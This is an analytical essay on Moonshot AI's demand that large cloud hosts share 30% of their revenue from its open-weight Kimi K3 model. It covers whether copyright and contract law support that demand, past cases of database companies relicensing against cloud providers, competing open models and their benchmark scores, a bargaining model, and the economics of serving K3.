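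Moonshot could also argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data. US law protects a creative selection of material, but automated filtering of web pages probably doesn't qualify. The argument would also be risky for Moonshot, because if the weights contain the training data in a form that copyright recognises, the owners of that data could sue Moonshot and its hosts. A court in Munich and the High Court in London have reached opposite conclusions about whether weights can be infringing copies, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

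The K3 download also includes code, which copyright is more likely to protect. But a host doesn't need most of it, since Moonshot's page explains how to run K3 with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that other people maintain.

Moonshot might have a slightly stronger case outside the United States. The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify. But that right is generally limited to people and companies based in the EU. In China, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in 2025 for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's photo-effects model. The court relied on unfair-competition law rather than copyright. The K3 licence doesn't say which country's law applies, so Moonshot could try suing in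 China, but a judgment there would mainly affect a cloud company's Chinese business.

### What would infringement cost?

A copyright owner who wins in a US court can recover its losses, plus any of the infringer's profits that those losses don't already account for. Suppose a cloud company made $100 million in revenue from K3 and spent $60 million on serving it, leaving a profit of $40 million. If the court accepted 30% of revenue as the price of a licence, Moonshot's loss would be $30 million, and it could also ask for the remaining $10 million of profit. The cloud company would argue that it would have negotiated a much lower rate, and that some of the profit came from its own data centres and sales staff.

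Moonshot could choose statutory damages instead, but only if it had registered K3 with the Copyright Office in time. Statutory damages go up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. K3 would probably count as one work, or at most a few, so the total would be very small for a company of Amazon's size.

An injunction would be a bigger deterrent than the damages, because a cloud company sells reliability. If a court ordered the company to stop serving K3, every customer that had built a product on the model would need another one at short notice.

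### Would downloading K3 create a contract?

Moonshot could sue for breach of contract even if it had no copyright, but it would have to show that the cloud company had agreed to the licence. American courts usually hold people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them. Clicking "I agree" is better evidence of agreement, and Meta requires that step before anyone downloads its Llama models from the official source. The K3 licence has no clause on how a user accepts it, and the commands on K3's download page fetch the model without requiring the user to agree to anything.

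Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not plausibly claim, as a hobbyist might, that they hadn't seen the licence terms, because they were negotiating with Moonshot over the separate agreement that those terms require. A court might therefore treat a download by one of them as acceptance. The company's best reply would be that it read the terms and rejected them. The licence is written as a grant of permission, and nobody needs permission to copy the weights if copyright doesn't protect them.

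A contract also binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Anyone may republish K3 as long as they keep the licence notice, but people who share models often leave such notices out. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 93.4% of the model repositories it examined had no licence file. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that when someone built an application on a model, a licence written specifically for machine learning was kept only 4.2% of the time. It advises rights holders to back up the licence with contracts or controlled access. A cloud company that took K3 from a copy without the notice might have no contract with Moonshot, though few judges would sympathise with a large company that did this on purpose.

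Even a valid contract might not be enforceable, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some claims under state contract law. The reasoning is that a company should not be able to use contract terms to forbid copying that copyright law allows. Courts disagree about which contract claims are preempted. The federal appeals court in Chicago almost always allows them. The one in New York refused to let Genius, a lyrics website, use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own.

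Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington State, and Google is based in California. Both states are in the Ninth Circuit, where Henderson and Lemley consider the law uncertain. In 2024, a federal judge in California rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to use its terms against a company that sold data copied from its site. He contrasted mass standard terms with a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated.

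Moonshot's licence only requires a large host to sign another agreement, without stating a price or including a promise to pay. Such a promise would help Moonshot because courts are less likely to override one.

The missing price would also make Moonshot's losses hard to prove. On $100 million of revenue, Moonshot would presumably claim $30 million. The cloud company might argue that the two sides would have settled on 10%, or $10 million, or that it would have refused to sign and sold an older Kimi model instead, so Moonshot had lost nothing. Moonshot's best evidence would be its agreements with smaller platforms. But if those platforms pay much less than 30%, Moonshot would not want to show the agreements to Amazon's lawyers.

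A signed agreement would solve most of these problems for Moonshot. It could set a price, choose the governing law and give Moonshot the right to check usage records, and a court would probably enforce it. A cloud company that signs would therefore give up a fairly good legal defence, so it has reason to demand a discount.

Trade secret law gives Moonshot little help because it only protects information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and Moonshot put K3's weights on a public website. Moonshot can still protect what it held back, such as its training data and methods. It could also share an unreleased model with a partner in confidence, but the model's weights would lose this protection once Moonshot published them.

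### Why a large cloud would probably sign anyway

Corporate customers want someone to take responsibility if a model causes legal trouble. A law firm might ask who pays if K3 copies a passage from a copyrighted book into a client's document. *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?*, which the law firm Reed Smith wrote shortly before K3's weights came out, says that companies selling closed models often promise to cover such claims, while open-weight licences typically disclaim all responsibility. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) says that customers who run open models themselves may have no such protection, but companies that host the models for them may offer it.

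A cloud company can therefore sell this protection as part of its service. Without Moonshot's agreement, it would also have to reassure the law firm about a possible lawsuit from Moonshot and what would happen if a court shut the service down. Many customers would choose another model to avoid these risks.

The cloud would also want Moonshot's help with later models. Microsoft, for example, had K3.1 Pro on sale almost as soon as it came out. A cloud that was fighting Moonshot in court could still download each new release, but it couldn't start work on hosting it until the day its competitors were already selling it.

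Some smaller hosts have already shown the benefits of cooperating with Moonshot. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reported that Together AI, an American company that runs open models, had announced a partnership with Moonshot covering K3 and its future open-weight models. Modal worked with Moonshot and the vLLM project to have K3 ready on its first day. DigitalOcean did its own engineering, then checked its results against Moonshot's benchmarks. Such checks are useful because a host that sets up a model badly may sell a worse version without realising it.

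Moonshot's strongest leverage is probably its control over its future models. It can't take K3 back, but it could keep the next model closed and supply it only to companies that had paid for K3.

Cloud companies also have their own licences to protect. Google, for example, attaches terms of use to its open-weight Gemma models. If Google argued in court that nobody can own a model's weights, other companies could use the same argument to ignore those terms.

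Moonshot has reasons to stay out of court too. If it lost, all American hosts would know they could stop paying. Henderson and Lemley also expect judges to have little sympathy for AI developers that trained on other people's material, and US officials accuse Moonshot of training on the outputs of American models. Writing in 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use.

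So the K3 licence may be more useful for starting negotiations than for winning lawsuits. The Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 similarly concluded in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) that licences like K3's had so far got hosts to negotiate but had not produced much revenue.

### What happened with MongoDB, Elastic and Redis

Database companies had the same complaint years before Moonshot did. They gave away their software, and cloud companies made money by running it for customers. Three database companies changed their licences in response.

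In October 2018, MongoDB adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the source code of everything they use to run that service. Big cloud companies were unlikely to do this, so in practice they had to buy a commercial licence or do without new versions. In January 2019, Amazon launched a substitute called DocumentDB, which accepted the same commands as an older version of MongoDB. Alibaba Cloud made a deal with MongoDB in October 2019 and sold the official product. MongoDB kept the SSPL, and its annual revenue grew from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later.

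Elastic announced in January 2021 that it would stop releasing new versions of its search engine, Elasticsearch, under the permissive Apache licence. A week later, Amazon said it would *fork* the last Apache version, which means developing it separately. Amazon named its fork OpenSearch. Elastic had sued Amazon for using the Elasticsearch name, and the companies settled in February 2022. In August 2024, Elastic began offering an open-source licence again, but Amazon stayed with OpenSearch and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

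Redis, which makes a database, dropped its permissive licence in March 2024. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon later sold Valkey for less than it charged for Redis. Microsoft kept its partnership with Redis and continued to offer the official version. Redis returned to an open-source licence in May 2025, by which time Valkey was well established.

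Amazon found a way around the new terms all three times. Chinese outlets reported in September that it is now sharing revenue with Moonshot. If so, the most likely reason for the change is that K3 is much harder to replace with a fork.

### Why forking doesn't work as well for a model

Copyright clearly protected the new database code, so Amazon couldn't copy it. Amazon could instead build on the older versions, which came with permissive licences, and its engineers could read the code, fix its faults and add new features. Other companies also contributed to the forks, OpenSearch and Valkey. Customers could switch without rewriting much of their own software, because the forks accepted nearly the same commands.

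K3 has weaker legal protection, but it is harder for a cloud company to develop on its own. Engineers can't improve its 2.8 trillion numbers by hand. They can train the model further, but building a successor takes new data, a great deal of computing power and skills that only a few companies have. Meeker points out that a model is extremely difficult to reproduce even with all the original materials, and Moonshot did not publish its training data.

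The nearest equivalent to a fork is to stay with an older Kimi model. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that K3 was the first to require hosts to make a deal. Amazon and Microsoft both already offer older Kimi models. Amazon added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock in February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Microsoft's catalogue page *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026) lists a coding model from June that Microsoft runs itself.

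Amazon's own programmers could keep OpenSearch competitive with Elasticsearch, but an old Kimi model will fall further behind with each new release unless someone pays to train it more.

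## Why would a cloud company pay when other open models cost nothing?

A cloud company that doesn't want to pay Moonshot can host another developer's new model, which is a better alternative than an old Kimi model. Several good ones are free, so the most the company should pay for K3 is the extra profit K3 brings compared with the best free model. That was probably a fair amount in July, but a rival had caught up by the time Reuters reported the talks in late August.

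A company's *outside option* is what it would earn without a deal. The side with the better outside option can more easily walk away, so it usually gets better terms. The big clouds have a good one because they can sell a customer a closed model instead, or rent them the chips to run K3 themselves. When K3's launch pushed down the big clouds' share prices, Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* called the sell-off misplaced, because a business that moved all its AI work to open-weight models would still need a cloud company's machines, storage and security.

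### What K3 offered at launch

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index the day after the launch. The index combines nine tests, mostly of practical work. K3 ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8. The best open-weight alternatives were well behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored 51, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44.

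On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks, K3 had a rating of 1,668 and GLM-5.2 had 1,514. If these ratings work like chess ratings, K3's work would beat GLM-5.2's about 71% of the time. A cloud company could reasonably expect some customers to pay more for K3.

K3 also did well on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It ranked first for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) with 1,679 points, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Fable 5 had 1,631, a gap that means people would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less.

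Morningstar's analysts doubted that K3 was as close to the American models in real work as it was on benchmarks, because developers of open-weight models often tune them for these tests. That is a fair general warning, but K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps private. K3's clearer weakness was that it made up an answer to 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, up from 39% for its predecessor.

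Demand was strong at first, and Moonshot struggled to meet it. K3 briefly entered the top ten on OpenRouter but had dropped out by about 20 August, according to Cheng in *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. Chinese models held six of the top places at the time.

Cheng suggests that K3's cost and the shortage of capacity may have held it back. Cost seems the better explanation, because other companies had been hosting K3 since late July. But OpenRouter users can switch to a cheaper model very easily, while a bank that buys through Azure or Bedrock has to get a new model approved first. The clouds' customers may therefore have been more willing to pay K3's price.

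### Why most customers need a host

Free weights are of little use to a customer who can't afford to run the model. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips with very fast connections between them, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack. K3's experts are spread across the chips, which must constantly exchange data. Linking more chips lets a host process many customers' requests at once and get more work out of each chip.

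A customer can run K3 on fewer than the recommended 64 chips. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, ran it on 16, the number Google also used in its instructions. The recommendation is therefore meant for running K3 efficiently and is higher than the minimum needed to load it.

Even 16 chips are too many for most customers. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, running 16 around the clock would cost $1,536 a day, enough to pay for about 17,000 of the law firm's 9-cent questions at Moonshot's launch prices. A firm that asks 500 questions a day would pay a host $45, and the host can use its chips for other customers when they would otherwise be idle.

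K3's hardware requirements help both Moonshot and the clouds in the negotiations. Customers need someone to host K3, so the clouds can earn money from it, but Moonshot also needs hosts to reach those customers. The requirements also make some of K3's competitors more attractive. Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, with 40 billion active at once, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion and 104 billion. It needs less memory and does less arithmetic for each token, so it should be much cheaper to serve.

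### What the substitutes cost

DeepSeek offers its models under a permissive licence, so a cloud company can host them without asking or paying. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much weaker than K3 but far cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.04 with V4 Pro and $0.94 with K3. DeepSeek released an updated version on 12 August, and Cheng reports that the update still cost less than a tenth as much per task as K3.

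Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest free substitute when K3 launched. It has an MIT licence, and Zhipu charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The law firm's question would cost 3.7 cents at those prices, compared with 9 cents for K3.

GLM-5.3, which followed on 14 August, costs the same per token but has a stricter licence. A company that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $10 billion over 12 months, must pass a Zhipu security review before using the model commercially, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The three clouds are all above that threshold. They would not have to share revenue, but Zhipu decides what the review involves, and an American cloud might not want a Chinese company inspecting its security. GLM-5.3 is therefore free for Amazon only if Zhipu approves. (The comparison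 page at Artificial Analysis marks both this licence and K3's as allowing unrestricted commercial use, which is wrong for companies of this size.)

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is not free for the big clouds. On 7 August, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users for a share of their revenue but had not settled the rate (Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*). Under the licence Alibaba issued soon afterwards, a company needs a separate commercial licence if it runs a Model as a Service business or an "AI work assistant" and has more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months. Internal use and some single-purpose tools are exempt (eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, 2026).

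Alibaba's threshold is two and a half times Moonshot's, but its licence also covers some application companies that Moonshot's does not. As with K3, large companies have to negotiate the price. The hosting company Vercel says they must get their licence from Alibaba Cloud, so Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be paying a direct competitor. They would also get fewer features than Alibaba's own customers. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says on the download page that the public version can't take images and that users can't turn off its step-by-step reasoning.

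Alibaba also released a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has about a hundredth of K3's parameters and can run on a good personal computer, yet it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. K3's score was 60 by then, up from 57, probably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index on 6 August. Because of that revision, scores from July and August aren't directly comparable.

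The table shows what a large cloud could choose from in August. The costs are averages per task in the index.

| Model | Score in August | Cost per task | What a large cloud needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | About $0.85 | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 | A security review by Zhipu |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 | A commercial licence from Alibaba Cloud |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | $0.44 | Nothing |
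| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | Not reported | Nothing |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below K3 | Less than a tenth of K3's | Nothing |

Qwen3.8-Max costs more per task than K3 because it generates far more tokens to finish the same work, even though Alibaba charges only $2 and $6 per million tokens. Customers who compare only token prices could easily choose the model that costs more per task.

Alibaba's decision to charge strengthened Moonshot's bargaining position by removing a free model nearly as good as K3. If Zhipu and DeepSeek also started charging, a cloud company that refused to pay Moonshot would have to use older or smaller models. But as long as one good developer keeps giving its models away, the others can't charge much more than the difference in quality is worth.

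### How long K3's lead lasted

K3's lead over other open models lasted less than a month. It launched on 16 July, six points ahead of GLM-5.2. Qwen3.8-Max came within two points at the beginning of August, and GLM-5.3 matched it on 14 August, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing, so cloud companies couldn't host it immediately. But when Reuters reported Moonshot's request on 26 August, they knew an equally good model was coming.

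In April, three developers released the three leading open-weight models within one week, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). One was Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6, which tied for first with a model from the phone maker Xiaomi.

A cloud company negotiating over K3 could therefore expect a free model to match it soon, which is a good reason not to commit to paying 30% for several years. It could ask for a short contract or a rate that falls as K3 ages. Moonshot's best reply is that it will keep releasing better models too. K3.1 Pro, unveiled in October, put Moonshot clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 again on several tests.

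Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, told Reuters that hosts pay for help running a model efficiently and for "early access for the next revision". He confirmed that DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement with Moonshot but wouldn't discuss its terms.

Amazon gained an even better alternative on 1 December, when it released its own open-weight model, Ergo. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with K3.1 Pro and other models. Amazon ran the DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench Science tests itself, except GLM-5.3's science test. The score for that test and all the AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard. The last row uses tasks from Amazon's own businesses.

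| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon's own software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 |

Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on only one of these four tests, the one that Amazon made itself. That test may be a good guide to Amazon's needs, but it is weaker evidence for other companies. Amazon also reports that Ergo came first among open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2, an outside coding test. But K3.1 Pro has a small lead on DeepSWE and in office work, and a large one in science, so Amazon's customers still have reasons to ask for Kimi.

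Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, according to *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* (Yang Liang, 2026). At those prices, the law firm's question would cost 2.6 cents, compared with 6.9 cents for K3.1 Pro from Microsoft. The difference is much smaller for long coding tasks, presumably because Ergo uses more tokens. Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per task, about 10% less than K3.1 Pro's.

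Amazon also keeps all of Ergo's revenue, and it has tuned the model for its own chips, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Ergo came out ten weeks after K3 reached Bedrock, so customers couldn't have used it as an alternative in September. But Amazon's negotiators presumably knew it was coming, and it will strengthen their position whenever the Moonshot contract comes up for renewal. Microsoft and Google can download Ergo too, though its licence involves trade-offs, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

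### How much did Moonshot need the clouds?

Moonshot needed the cloud companies' chips and customers more than their cash. It had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) at the end of 2025. Cheng reports that it raised about $3 billion between January and May and another $3.5 billion in July. That makes roughly $8 billion before expenses, so Moonshot could afford to wait for a better offer.

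Moonshot could not quickly turn that money into computing capacity. It had to pause new subscriptions in July but had resumed them by late August. K3 was also slow on Moonshot's own API. On 21 July, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took an average of 56 minutes to finish a long office task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. This was partly because K3 took many steps and wrote a lot of text, but Moonshot's slow service added to the delay.

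The chip shortage limited what Moonshot could earn without a deal. If the clouds didn't offer K3, some of their customers would buy it from Moonshot directly, but Moonshot couldn't serve many more people. For the same reason, a deal would cost Moonshot little. Unlike a developer with spare capacity, it would mostly lose customers it was already struggling to serve. This could change if Moonshot gets more chips.

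Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). But the company was still losing money. Warren Yang, in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*, cautions that AI companies often calculate recurring revenue by multiplying one month's usage by twelve. This can exaggerate their prospects, because developers may try a model for a few weeks and then stop using it.

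Even a modest share of the clouds' K3 sales would add meaningfully to Moonshot's revenue. If the three clouds together sold $500 million of K3 a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $150 million, half of its recurring revenue in June, and a 10% share would bring $50 million. Most of this would be profit, because the clouds would pay for the machines.

Moonshot's planned stock market listing made cloud revenue more valuable to the company and gave it a reason to hurry. In early September, Moonshot filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that Moonshot was still discussing revenue sharing with the cloud companies. K3 appeared on Bedrock less than three weeks later.

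At a valuation of $50 billion, investors would be paying about $167 for each dollar of recurring revenue that Moonshot had in June. At that ratio, another $10 million a year from Amazon would add about $1.7 billion to Moonshot's value. Investors are unlikely to apply the ratio so strictly, but a contract with Amazon would also help with two of their main worries, which Yang identifies as profit margins and whether customers will stay. Moonshot might therefore prefer a 10% share before the listing to a 30% share one year after it.

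The listing also gave Moonshot a reason to refuse a low rate. A prospectus might have to disclose the rate, and other hosts would ask for the same terms if they learned that Amazon paid only 5%.

### An illustrative bargain

Suppose, using invented figures, that K3 would bring a host 100 in revenue and cost 50 to serve, leaving a profit of 50 before any payment to Moonshot. Without K3, the host would offer those customers a model with no license fee and make a profit of only 30, because some customers would go elsewhere and the rest would pay less.

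The most that the host can pay is the difference between the two profits:

maximum payment = revenue from K3 − cost of serving K3 − profit without K3 = 100 − 50 − 30 = 20

Suppose a host makes 50 from K3 before paying Moonshot, and would make 30 from a free model. If it pays Moonshot 20, it keeps 30, the same as it would make with the free model. If it pays 30, it keeps only 20, so it should refuse, even though it would still be making money from K3.

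Moonshot wouldn't accept less than it would earn without the deal. Suppose that is 5, because some of the customers would buy K3 from Moonshot itself or from another host that pays it. Any payment between 5 and 20 then leaves both sides better off. The deal creates a total gain of 15, so an even split gives each side 7.5 more than it would otherwise have. Moonshot gets 12.5, or 12.5% of K3's revenue of 100, and the host keeps 37.5.

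An even split is only a convenient assumption. The side that can wait longer usually gets more, and here that was probably the cloud company, which had many other models to sell in the meantime. Moonshot wanted a deal before its listing, and K3 was losing its lead.

The next table changes one or two of the figures at a time. Moonshot's outside option stays at 5.

| Case | Serving cost | Host's profit without K3 | Most the host can pay | Moonshot's share in an even split |
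|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12.5 |
| The free model improves | 50 | 40 | 10 | 7.5 |
| More customers insist on K3 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 17.5 |
| K3 is cheaper to serve | 40 | 30 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Customers insist on K3 and it is much cheaper to serve | 30 | 15 | 55 | 30 |

A host will accept 30 only if its serving cost and its profit without K3 total no more than 70. If its serving cost is 50, for example, its profit from the free model can't exceed 20. At a total of exactly 70, Moonshot takes the whole benefit of the deal. For an even split to give Moonshot 30, the total must be only 45, as in the last row.

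Low serving costs alone may not persuade a cloud company to pay for K3, because the techniques that make K3 cheaper to run often work on free models too. If they do, the company's profit from hosting free models also rises. Moonshot needs customers who specifically want Kimi and would switch providers if they couldn't get it.

Competition between cloud companies could give one a reason to pay for K3. If K3 is available on Amazon's Bedrock but not on Microsoft's Foundry, a Microsoft customer who needs it may move to Amazon and take other work, such as data storage, with them. Microsoft would then weigh Moonshot's price against losing the whole account. Amazon's decision to offer K3 in September may have put some of this pressure on Microsoft, although Microsoft's customers could already get K3 through Fireworks.

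A 30% rate could also make sense if the contract included more than permission to host K3, such as early access to new models, engineering help or a promise that Moonshot would handle legal claims. If those extras were worth 10 to the host in the original example, it could pay up to 30. Without them, a rate near 30% would be hard to justify for a model that a free competitor had matched within a month.

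## What would a 30% share cost a host, and how would it be counted?

At K3's launch prices, a host would owe Moonshot $1.80 of every $6.00 it earns under a 30% share. If serving the model costs half of what the host charges, the host's profit would fall from 50% of revenue to 20%. In published measurements, the cost is well below half on the newest chips, so a large cloud company could probably pay 30% and still make money. The amount owed is fairly simple to calculate when customers pay by the token, but much harder when they pay with credits or reserve capacity in advance.

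### The cost at list prices

Suppose customers pay K3's launch prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, send three input tokens for every output token, and have no cached input. Four million tokens then cost $24, an average of $6.00 per million. A 30% share would give Moonshot $1.80 per million and leave the host $4.20 for its serving cost and profit.

If serving costs $3.00 per million tokens, the 30% share cuts the host's profit from $3.00 to $1.20 per million tokens, a 60% drop. A host whose profit was 30% of revenue before the share would make no profit after paying it.

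To make $3.00 again, the host would have to charge about $8.57, because Moonshot also takes 30% of any price increase:

new price = old price ÷ (1 − share) = $6.00 ÷ 0.7 = $8.57

That is a 43% price increase, whatever the serving cost. This calculation assumes that customers keep buying as many tokens at the higher price, which is unlikely when they can switch to another host. To get back to a 50% margin, the host would have to charge $15.00.

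Microsoft charges less for K3.1 Pro on Foundry, at $2.30 per million input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens. With the same mix of tokens, the average price is $4.60 and a 30% share is $1.38, leaving $3.22. If K3.1 Pro also costs $3.00 to serve, the share would cut Microsoft's profit from $1.60 to $0.22 per million tokens, or from 35% of revenue to 5%. Moonshot would receive less per token than at K3's launch price, but the payment would take a larger part of the host's profit.

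### How caching changes the price

Most K3 traffic earns far less than $6.00 per million tokens. Coding agents send the whole history of their work with each request, so most of their input is cached, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens.

Artificial Analysis assumes that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output, which gives an average price of $2.31 per million tokens. Real traffic can include a larger share of cached input. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports that input made up 97.3% of the K3 tokens customers bought from Moonshot through OpenRouter in October, and that 94.3% of this input came from the cache. At the prices customers paid, that mix averages about $0.83 per million tokens.

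The last row of the table uses a typical request from a coding agent, with 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. These are the medians in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, which describes a test based on recorded coding sessions. I assume that 95% of the input comes from the cache.

 

| Traffic | Average price per million tokens | 30% share | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three input tokens per output token, no caching | $6.00 | $1.80 | $4.20 |
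| Artificial Analysis' mix | $2.31 | $0.69 | $1.62 |
| Moonshot's K3 sales on OpenRouter, October | $0.83 | $0.25 | $0.58 |
| Typical coding-agent request, 95% cached | $0.48 | $0.14 | $0.34 |

The law firm's questions show the same effect on a smaller scale. Moonshot's 30% comes to 2.7 cents on the first question about a contract and 1.2 cents on the second, when most of the contract is in the cache.

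### What serving K3 costs

SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip industry, runs its coding-agent test on different chips and publishes the cost per million tokens. That cost counts input and output tokens together, and nearly all of them are cached input. The comparable price is therefore the $0.48 in the last row of the table. Using $6.00 instead would greatly overstate how profitable K3 is.

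The cost depends heavily on speed. A host can serve many customers at once on the same chips, but each then gets an answer more slowly. The next table uses costs from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* for two Nvidia systems. The GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack, while the B300 comes in smaller servers. Speed is the number of tokens each user receives per second.

| System | Speed | Serving cost per million tokens | Profit before the share | Profit after a 30% share |
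|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 76 | $0.036 | 93% | 63% |
| GB300 NVL72 | 119 | $0.058 | 88% | 58% |
| GB300 NVL72 | 161 | $0.065 | 86% | 56% |
| B300 | 76 | $0.14 | 71% | 41% |
| B300 | 119 | $0.19 | 60% | 30% |
| B300 | 161 | $0.30 | 38% | 8% |

A host with GB300 racks could pay 30% and still keep more than half of its revenue. A host that used B300 servers to offer the highest speed would keep very little, because at that speed the system handles only about one coding agent at a time. At Microsoft's lower price for K3.1 Pro, the same host would lose about 4 cents per million tokens, assuming the newer model costs as much to serve as K3.

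A real host would earn less than these profits. SemiAnalysis warms up each system, then measures it for an hour under steady load, but a real host has quiet nights and keeps spare chips for busy periods. If the chips do half as much work, each token costs about twice as much. At 119 tokens per second, a GB300 host breaks even when it sells 12% of its capacity, or 17% if it pays Moonshot a 30% share. For a B300 host, the share raises the break-even point from 40% to 57%.

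The figures also assume that the host is a very large cloud company that owns its chips, and that each GB300 costs it $2.31 an hour and each B300 $2.26. A smaller host that rents GB300 chips at $4 an hour would pay about 73% more for them. Sales staff and customer support cost extra.

Hosts can lose heavily by running K3 on older chips. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $4.85 per million tokens on Nvidia's H200, about ten times what the traffic would earn. The cost is high partly because nobody has written the specially tuned software that K3 needs on that generation of chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

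Better software can also cut costs quickly on new hardware. In earlier measurements, SemiAnalysis put the GB300's cost at $0.11 per million tokens when each user received 89 tokens per second. The newer figure is about half that, at a higher speed. A 30% share that looks expensive when a host signs a contract may be affordable a few months later if prices don't fall as fast as costs.

### What hosts charge

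Prices have been falling too. In August, 腾讯科技 found that hosts charged unusually similar prices for K3, given that they had different costs and could set their own prices. It had no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge.

By late November, hosts' prices for K3 varied widely. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* listed 28 offers from 19 hosts, some of which sold K3 at more than one speed. Ten offers still had the launch prices of $3 and $15. Nine were priced below 50 cents per million input tokens and handled about 59% of the traffic.

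The most popular offer charged $0.276 per million tokens for new input, $0.13 for cached input and $9.60 for output. At those prices, the typical coding-agent request would bring the host about $0.17 per million tokens, compared with $0.48 at the launch prices. After paying Moonshot 30%, the host would have about $0.12 left. That would cover the cost of a GB300 rack but not of a B300 system, which costs $0.14 even at the slowest speed in the table.

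These prices show how hard it would be for hosts to pass a 30% share on to developers who can easily change hosts. Microsoft and Amazon have more room to charge extra because their corporate customers are slower to move. The prices don't show whether the hosts pay Moonshot.

### Which revenue would count?

A contract has to say what revenue the 30% applies to. 腾讯科技 reported that, under their agreement, Chinasoft and Moonshot share revenue from Kimi tokens and any other revenue from their cooperation. A large cloud company would probably want a narrower definition.

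Discounts are the simplest example. Suppose a big customer negotiates 25% off the $6.00 average price and pays $4.50, while serving still costs $3.00. If Moonshot takes 30% of what the customer pays, it gets $1.35 and the host makes $0.15. If it takes 30% of the list price, it gets $1.80 and the host loses $0.30. A host would insist on using the discounted price, but Moonshot would then want protection against a host that sold K3 cheaply to attract customers for its other services.

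Some discounts are part of the normal price list. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batch work, which customers don't need immediately, at 60% of the standard rate. A contract could treat such a discount differently from one that a salesperson offers a single customer.

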